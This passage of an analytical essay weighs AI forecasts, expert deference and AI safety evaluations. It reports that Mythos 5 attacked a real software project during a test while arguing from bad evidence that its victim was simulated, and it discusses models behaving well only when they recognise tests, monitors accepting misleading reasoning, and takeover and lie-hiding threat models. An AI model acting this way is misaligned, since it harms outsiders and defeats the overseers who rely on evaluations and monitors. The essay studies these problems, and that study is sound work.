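The improvement in later Claude models is hard to interpret, because they also suspected much more often that they were in an alignment test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains it. Suppose a model recognizes the test in a share q of runs and never attacks in those, but attacks in a share a of the others. The measured rate is then

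a(1 − q)

If Mythos 5.1 were as willing to attack as Mythos 5, attacking in about 60 per cent of the runs it did not recognize as a test, it would have to recognize the test in 99.5 per cent of runs to score 0.3 per cent. That rate is so high that some of the drop is probably real improvement. But it is hard to measure how often a model recognizes a test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2 per cent of its runs, yet when asked afterwards what the exercise was for, it gave that answer 45 per cent of the time. A clean record is also limited evidence. Opus 5.5 did not attack in 300 runs, but a model that attacks in 1 per cent of runs on average would have about a 5 per cent chance of the same result.

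GPT-6 Astra's result may overstate how often it would attack a target it believed was real, since in 89 per cent of runs it stated that the results of its actions were fabricated. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise evaluators to take such behaviour seriously, because Mythos 5 also described its real victim as simulated.

Interpretability may help to show whether a model behaves well in tests only because it recognises them. In 2025, Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being tested and found that misbehaviour increased somewhat. This check requires researchers to find the right representations in each new model, so it depends on how well their tools carry over.

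The replay also showed a limit of monitoring a model's reasoning. When the team asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, it often argued from bad evidence that he was simulated. In 90 per cent of answers it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files. In 12 per cent it treated the date, 2026, as evidence that the situation was fake, though Anthropic had released the model in June of that year. All the clearly invalid arguments the team found favoured continuing the attack. A monitor that reads such arguments may accept them, and Anthropic concluded that its own monitor would probably have missed a similar incident for this reason. Even so, Järviniemi and colleagues could not have understood the incident without the written reasoning. If the model had reasoned in hidden states, they would have had only its actions and its answers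 to questions.

### Whether safety methods get more than one real test

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think that success with present models will reveal little about the case that matters most. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that builders grow an AI system through training without designing its motives, and that many different motives can produce the same good behaviour in training. Evolution, for example, gave people a taste for sweetness that once led them to nourishing food but now also draws them to sweeteners with no calories. Likewise, an AI's motives may lead to very different behaviour once it has new options.

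One of those options would be to take control from people. A system too weak to do so has reason to cooperate whatever its motives, because people can correct it or switch it off. Builders can test a method on such systems as often as they like. But the first system that could succeed would be in a new situation, and if the method failed there, nobody would be left to try again. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but cannot repair in flight. If a method worked on all 100 weak systems tested, that would suggest a failure rate below 3 per cent on similar systems, but none of those tests would have covered the new situation.

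Others expect gradual change, with time to find and correct mistakes. In a 2022 reply to Yudkowsky, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano agreed that people have to get alignment right on the first critical attempt, but argued that they can learn from experiments and failures before it. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it had come to see the first artificial general intelligence as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. If each system is only a little more capable than the last, builders never have to apply a method to a system very different from those they tested it on. Dangerous tendencies should also cause small incidents before large ones. AISI's incident fits this view well, because the attack did no harm and led the institute to improve its security and monitoring.

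But correction takes time. AISI published its analysis almost three months after the incident, and by then OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra. The rate of attacks in AISI's exercises had risen from 0 to 32 per cent over just three of the GPT models it tested. If automated research speeds up progress, builders will have less time to learn from one model before releasing the next.

Yudkowsky and Soares could also accept that abilities will grow gradually, since their argument requires only that a system eventually becomes able to succeed. A gradualist can reply that evaluators don't have to wait until then. They can give a weaker model what looks like a real chance to escape control and see whether the model takes it. This works only if the model cannot tell the test from a real opportunity. Recent models are increasingly aware of tests, which strengthens Yudkowsky and Soares's position. If researchers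 found a reliable way to measure or remove that awareness, the gradualists would have a much stronger case.

### Steven Byrnes on brain-like systems

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, doubts that language models will lead to the most dangerous systems, which he expects to have a design closer to the human brain's. In online essays since 2022, he has argued that one part of the brain starts with little knowledge and learns a model of the world throughout life. Another part, mostly fixed by evolution, provides the drives that reward some outcomes and punish others. He thinks an AI built this way would learn continually and plan how to get more reward.

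Byrnes thinks a brain-like AI system would need different safety work from language models. In his view, language models behave decently largely because they imitate people, and alignment training only has to strengthen the better side of what they imitate. A brain-like system would learn to predict people without acting like them. Its builders would have no human-like character to start from, so its motives would depend mainly on the reward function they wrote.

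A reward based only on what overseers can observe would teach the system to avoid getting caught. Suppose a lie gains it 10 points, and overseers catch one lie in five and deduct 30 points each time. Lying would still gain 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 4 points on average. The overseers would have to catch more than a third of lies for honesty to score higher, and the system would keep getting better at hiding them. Byrnes therefore studies how the brain's built-in drives produce compassion, hoping that builders could give an AI something similar.

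If he is right, evaluators could still test such a system's behaviour, but the results would soon be out of date because its weights would keep changing. Some interpretability tools might work on its learned model of the world. Methods that depend on written reasoning or on a character learned from human text would be of little use.

Nobody has built a system like this that is as capable as a frontier model, so Byrnes must rely on neuroscience and theory, while his critics can point to the progress of language models. But a milder form of his concern already applies. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that Mythos 5's training favoured any reasoning that let the model finish its tasks, whether or not the evidence supported that reasoning. As developers use more reinforcement learning, imitation may influence models' behaviour less. A laboratory could investigate this now by giving copies of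 one model increasing amounts of reinforcement learning and checking at what point findings about the original stop predicting the copies' behaviour.

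## When to defer to builders about successor systems

A government minister who has to decide on rules for a successor system cannot repeat AISI's exercises or refit a scaling curve. She has to rely on other people, but builders, forecasters, safety theorists and academic critics tell her different things. Deference means adopting someone's judgement, or moving towards it, because of who they are rather than because of arguments one can check.

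Philosophers disagree about how far laypeople should defer to experts. Some think a layperson should treat an expert as an authority, whose judgement replaces the layperson's own reasons, as when a patient takes the dose a doctor prescribes. Others think the layperson should treat the expert as an adviser and weigh their opinion along with other evidence. The authority view gives little guidance when experts contradict each other, because two incompatible judgements cannot both replace one's own. Builders disagree even about whether the transformer will last, so it makes more sense to treat them as advisers on successor systems.

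### The argument against deferring

The case against deferring to builders about successors can be set out in five steps:

1. Builders have authority about AI because of what they know about present systems.
2. Successor systems will differ from present systems.
3. Knowledge of present systems does not hold for systems that differ from them.
4. So builders have no special authority about successors.
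5. So other people should not defer to builders about successors.

The third step is false as it stands, because much of what builders know has already survived large changes. To repair it, a critic must show that the knowledge needed for a particular question fails for a particular kind of successor. Predicting whether a laboratory could train a large hybrid model within a year mostly requires scaling and engineering know-how, which has carried over well in the past. The critic has a much better case on whether a brain-like system would deceive its overseers, because answering that requires knowledge of how AI systems behave.

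The argument also treats expertise as a stock of facts. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman defines it more broadly, as a large body of true beliefs and the skill to answer new questions in the field. Builders who had memorized the 2020 scaling exponent were wrong two years later, but those who knew how to fit the curves could correct it.

Whether a layperson should defer to builders about successor systems depends on how builders compare with the alternatives. Suppose builders correctly answer 85 per cent of yes-or-no questions about present systems but only 65 per cent of those about a successor, while academic critics correctly answer 60 per cent of the questions about the successor. Builders have lost most of their advantage over guessing, but they are still the best people to ask. Their lower accuracy is a reason to stop deferring to them only if someone else knows more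 or the layperson would do at least as well alone.

Other experts' knowledge may not carry over to successor systems either. A critic who argues that AI cannot plan usually relies on experiments with present language models, and a forecaster who extends a benchmark trend relies on present models' scores. Sutton and Byrnes are partial exceptions, since they draw on reinforcement learning theory and neuroscience, but nobody has tested their ideas on a system as capable as a frontier model. Perhaps nobody knows much about some successors. In that case a layperson should consider a wide range of outcomes possible and not treat the builders' ignorance as evidence that their critics are right.

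### Conditions for trusting an expert

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a layperson can use to choose between experts: the arguments they give, how many other experts agree with them, what others think of their competence (including formal credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records. Track records are especially useful because a person can often check an outcome without understanding the reasoning behind a forecast. For example, someone who can't solve any of the problems on a mathematics test can still see whether AI reached the predicted score.

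Agreement among builders at different companies is weaker evidence than the number of companies suggests, because their views may not be independent. Axios describes frontier AI as "a single, tightly connected ecosystem" whose companies invest in one another and hire from the same small group of researchers. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, so that a thousand of them provide no more evidence than the guru alone. Suppose a builder is three times as likely to predict rapid progress if it is coming as if it isn't. If the odds were even beforehand, her prediction raises them to 3 to 1. A second, equally reliable builder who reached the same view independently would raise them to 9 to 1, but one who copied the first would leave them at 3 to 1.

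Builders' financial interests can lead them to overstate what AI will be able to do and understate its risks. A researcher with shares in her company gains if investors expect powerful AI and regulators expect little danger, so her predictions of rapid progress and her reassurances about risk both deserve some skepticism. A warning that could slow her company down is more credible, although companies can also use warnings to advertise how powerful their models are.

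In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein agree on two conditions for expert intuition. The environment must be regular enough to offer reliable cues, and the expert needs enough practice and feedback to learn them. They had expected to disagree, because Klein had studied the successes of expert intuition and Kahneman its failures. Experienced neonatal nurses could detect dangerous infections before blood tests did, because sick infants show early signs and the nurses had seen many cases. But highly educated experts were no better than ordinary newspaper readers at long-term political forecasting, which Kahneman and Klein think is impossible.

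Builders meet both conditions for some questions. They see the results of many small training runs, often within days, and the results follow regular curves. But nobody has practised predicting when the first artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, because it can happen only once. Kahneman and Klein call this mixture "fractionated expertise" and consider it the norm among professionals. Auditors, for instance, may be good at judging accounts receivable but bad at spotting fraud. A builder may not notice when she moves from questions she can judge well to ones she can't, because a mistaken intuition can feel just as convincing as a skilled one.

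Experts can also learn the wrong lesson from their environment. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling patients' tongues, without washing his hands in between, and so gave them the disease he had predicted. Similarly, a laboratory that doubts a new architecture could give it little computation and few engineers, then take the poor results that follow as proof that the doubt was justified. Tworek recalls that OpenAI made only three or four serious attempts to replace the transformer, which suggests that this is a real possibility.

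A different danger is judging outside one's own field, which the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne called "epistemic trespassing" in 2019. One of his examples is Linus Pauling, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist who promoted large doses of vitamin C as a treatment for cancer. Ballantyne points out that many important questions combine several fields, so an expert in one is an outsider in the others. He recommends more modesty and more collaboration between fields. Whether a successor will cause a disaster is such a question, because it depends on how the system behaves, how well people secure it and how governments respond, and nobody is an expert on all of these.

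These conditions apply to builders' rivals as much as to builders:

| Group | Interests | Independence | Good feedback on | Outside their field on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builders | Pay, shares, their company's success | Low, with much movement between few companies | Training runs and benchmarks | Institutions and social effects |
| Forecasters | Reputation, and sometimes a policy they support | Mixed, since many use builders' data | Questions that settle within a year or two | The design of new systems |
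| Theorists | Attachment to a thesis, sometimes a company based on it | Fairly high | Very little so far | Training at the largest scale |
| Academic critics | Reputation and research funding | Fairly high, though they read the same papers | Experiments on released models | Unreleased models and frontier engineering |

None of the four groups does well on every count. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, goes further and argues that experts' judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than novices', and that experts have much the same biases. But an average over many professions can hide large differences between tasks such as detecting an infection and predicting a revolution. Mizrahi's pessimism is most convincing for questions that offer little feedback, which include most of the important ones about successors.

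Applying these tests also takes some expertise. A layperson can count correct forecasts, but she may not know whether builders who predict benchmark scores well are also better at predicting accidents.

### Track records on ability

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still expected too little. Company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly. Some of the forecasts Todd checked were a long way off:

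| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% reliability, by the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
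| AI solving an open mathematics problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median AI researcher) | September 2026 |

METR's time horizon is how long a person takes to do the software tasks that AI can complete at a given success rate. Todd was more optimistic than most forecasters on the two benchmarks, so most of them were even further off. The 2054 figure comes from a survey of over 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences. Todd also did badly on this question, giving AI only a 7 per cent chance of solving such a problem by December 2027. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to predict it, in July 2025. Gary Marcus, a well-known academic critic of language models, called the forecast "pure fantasy".

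Todd suggests that when company leaders say something will happen in six months, we should read that as six to 18. Their record looks worse in other evidence. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent forecasts by September 2026, and only one, of a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, had come true. The misses included Dario Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90 per cent of code by 2025 and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. However, five is a very small sample, and the ledger deliberately collects the loudest predictions and counts late successes as misses. Builders now code mostly through AI, so Amodei was arguably too early about his own industry, though wrong about programmers in general.

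Jerry Tworek's record shows the limits of inside knowledge. In 2024, while helping to build OpenAI's reasoning models, he expected AGI in 2025. Few people knew more about the method that was about to transform the field. He was right that it mattered but wrong about how soon it would lead to AGI. If Todd's correction also works for longer forecasts, "in one year" means one to three years, which would move the end of Tworek's forecast to 2027. But the correction is based on a short period, and AGI is harder to define than a benchmark score.

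Many academics made the opposite prediction. In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76 per cent of respondents said that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. People often cite this result against builders' optimism, but nobody can yet tell whether the majority was right, because the question had no deadline and people can disagree about what counts as a current approach. Builders have since greatly expanded reinforcement learning. Someone who considers that part of the current approach will see the progress of 2026 as evidence against the majority, while someone who considers it new can say that scaling alone was not enough.

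In one survey, 352 AI researchers made forecasts about 32 milestones. About six years later, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared their answers with events and concluded that, overall, they had got it "just right". A later survey's forecast about mathematics was wrong by almost three decades. Forecasters' records, like builders', may therefore not carry over from one period to the next.

Short-term forecasts have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 per cent and the actual score was 40.7. The forecast for OSWorld, a test of using a computer, was 60 per cent, and the result was 72.6. On Cybench, a test of hacking ability, forecasters were 20 percentage points too low. These forecasts were much more accurate than those for 2026 in Todd's comparison, partly because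 they looked only a year ahead and partly because progress in mathematics then became much faster.

Some long-range forecasts by outsiders have also held up. Daniel Kokotajlo published one in 2021, a year before OpenAI hired him. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that a reader who missed the date might have mistaken it for "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of the last four years". Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 to found the AI Futures Project, so forecasters and insiders overlap. The project published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimate that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. They later raised their estimate to about 75 per cent, and Todd gives a range of 70 to 90. The scenario was therefore too fast, but more accurate than most forecasts of the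 time.

These comparisons favour people who tend to expect rapid progress, because they cover a period in which progress was rapid. The same tendency can lead to errors in a slower field, as with Geoffrey Hinton's forecast that AI would make radiologists obsolete, another of the ledger's misses. A fairer test would also include questions on which optimists were likely to be wrong, such as AI's effect on economic output and employment. Todd mentions that most forecasters correctly expected little effect by now.

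Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but that researchers still have to find out how much worse they do on other kinds. Conditional questions are one such kind, and many questions about successors are conditional, such as whether accidents will become more common if laboratories adopt continual learning. So a layperson who decides to trust an AI forecaster instead of builders also has to ask whether its skill will carry over to these questions.

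### The AI Futures Project's change of mind

The AI Futures Project regularly revises its forecasts, and its 2026 revisions show how unstable even careful forecasts can be. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their dates were only slightly earlier and that better methods had made them somewhat more confident.

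Then METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated on 10 November that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Even in the most aggressive version of their August model, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4 per cent chance. All of them now think a superhuman AI researcher is likely to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. They define this as AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, gave only a 50 per cent chance of its arriving before 2029. They also now give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

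It is reasonable to change a forecast a lot after such a surprise. But a model that gave the observed result less than a 4 per cent chance was probably wrong, and Lifland and colleagues say they could not firmly establish why. Anyone who adopted their August view would have been overconfident, and anyone who adopts their November view could be too.

The update uses several methods, most of which give dates between early 2027 and mid-2028. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because several use METR's estimate or other figures from Anthropic. If the speed-up at Anthropic is temporary or mismeasured, those methods will all be wrong. The forecasters also depend on builders for their most important evidence, much of which Anthropic redacted from METR's report. A minister who turns to these forecasters for a second opinion is therefore still indirectly deferring to builders.

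### Track records on risk

Almost all of these records concern what AI can do or how much money it earns, and none of them shows who is good at predicting harm. The closest thing to a test of risk forecasts was a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports that 169 forecasters spent four months on questions about catastrophic and existential risks. According to the published results, the median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 per cent, while the median AI expert put it at 3 per cent. Nobody can score these forecasts before 2100.

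A forecaster's record of predicting AI abilities has some bearing on their risk estimates, since many dangers require an ability that AI does not yet have. Someone who expects that ability to arrive decades later than it does will probably underestimate the danger in the meantime. Superforecasters' poor record on ability is therefore a reason to give their low risk estimates less weight. It is not a reason to accept a high estimate, because someone can correctly predict that a model will be able to write malicious code and still be wrong about whether it will attack anyone.

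People could build a track record of predicting smaller harms. Before a new model came out, builders, forecasters and critics could each predict how often it would attack an outsider in AISI's simulated exercises, or how many serious incidents its developer would report within six months. The answers would arrive soon enough to learn from, as Kahneman and Klein's second condition requires. People would still disagree about how useful such a record is for predicting catastrophe. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the first system that could take control to be in a new situation, so a forecaster's success with earlier systems would not reassure them much.

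### A rule for combining estimates

A layperson who trusts builders only partly can combine their estimate with others'. Suppose builders put the chance that a successor will cause a serious accident at 5 per cent, and outsiders put it at 20 per cent. Let c be the probability that the builders' relevant knowledge carries over. The simplest rule uses the builders' figure b if it does and the outsiders' figure o if it does not:

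P = cb + (1 − c)o

With c = 0.7, the result is 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 20 = 9.5 per cent. Other values of c give:

| Probability that builders' knowledge carries over | Combined estimate |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 5% |
| 0.9 | 6.5% |
| 0.7 | 9.5% |
| 0.5 | 12.5% |
| 0.3 | 15.5% |
| 0 | 20% |

Each change of 0.1 in c moves the estimate by 1.5 percentage points, which can be enough to change a decision. If a safeguard were justified only when the risk was above 10 per cent, a minister should adopt it only if she put c below two thirds. She should also choose a new value of c for each question. She might use 0.9 when asking whether a training run will succeed, but only 0.4 when asking how a continually learning system will behave after a year. With the same two estimates, a c of 0.4 gives a risk of 14 per cent.

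The rule assumes that the outsiders' figure is correct if builders' knowledge fails to carry over. But builders would then be running a system they did not understand, which is dangerous in itself. If the chance of an accident in that case were 30 per cent, the combined estimate would be 12.5 per cent. Builders may also have allowed for their own ignorance already. Suppose they reached 5 per cent by giving their knowledge a 90 per cent chance of carrying over and using the outsiders' 20 per cent for the rest. Their estimate if it does carry over would then be about 3.3 per cent, since 0.9 × 3.3 + 0.1 × 20 is about 5. Using 3.3 per cent in the rule, with c = 0.7, gives 8.3 per cent. The original calculation would therefore have counted part of the doubt twice.

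The rule also leaves out shared error among builders. If N people make errors of similar size, and the correlation between any two people's errors is ρ, the average of their estimates is about as accurate as that of

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent people. For 100 builders with a correlation of 0.5, this is 100/50.5, or about two. Someone who hears 100 builders say 5 per cent should therefore be hardly more confident than if she had heard two who had never met. Nobody knows the real correlation, but builders work on the same family of systems, read the same papers and change jobs within the same few companies, so it is unlikely to be small. Outsiders can share errors too, especially if most of them got their 20 per cent from the same book or blog.

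### Institutions and unreleased models

Builders might know exactly what a successor will be able to do and still be poor guides to its effects. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to improve quickly and to transform society, but they think the transformation will go only as fast as people and organizations can change. In their example, AI may find new drugs much faster, but each drug still has to go through clinical trials that take years. Suppose finding a drug takes four years and testing it takes eight. AI that found drugs instantly would shorten the process only from 12 years to eight, and making that AI better at finding drugs would not shorten it any further. Someone who knows how regulators approve trials could then forecast AI's effect on medicine better than someone who knows how to train the model.

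Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones, based partly on their experiment in which reviewers rejected two papers by AI agents. If they are right, builders who judge progress mainly by benchmarks will overestimate how useful their models are on other tasks. Kapoor and colleagues announced these views together with a new research organization devoted to such bottlenecks, so they have a professional interest in treating bottlenecks as important, as builders do with models.

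Only builders see the strongest models before release, which is a real advantage. On 1 December, AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) linked to a November report that Anthropic was delaying the training of its next model because of concerns about safety and self-improvement. The company presumably based that decision on results that outsiders had not seen. Access to unreleased models may also explain why company leaders forecast ability better than superforecasters did.

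But the advantage is limited. If a laboratory's internal model is six months ahead of the public ones, that helps its staff forecast the next six months, but helps much less with the next five years. Studying an unreleased transformer also teaches them little about a successor with a different architecture. And laboratories can share what they see, as Anthropic did with METR, so outsiders can ask for access instead of deferring. A company that says its private results justify its forecast, but won't let anyone independent examine them, is asking outsiders to take more on trust than necessary.

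Kapoor and colleagues' argument also applies better to some effects than to others, because slow institutions can delay a successor's benefits without delaying the harm it could do through computers that are already connected. A hospital has to approve an AI system before patients can benefit from it, but no institution had to adopt Mythos 5 before it attacked a real software project during AISI's test. Kapoor and colleagues partly allow for this by calling for society to become more resilient, which requires early warning of what new models can do. Builders are the best source of that warning, even if other people know more about how quickly hospitals and governments will change.
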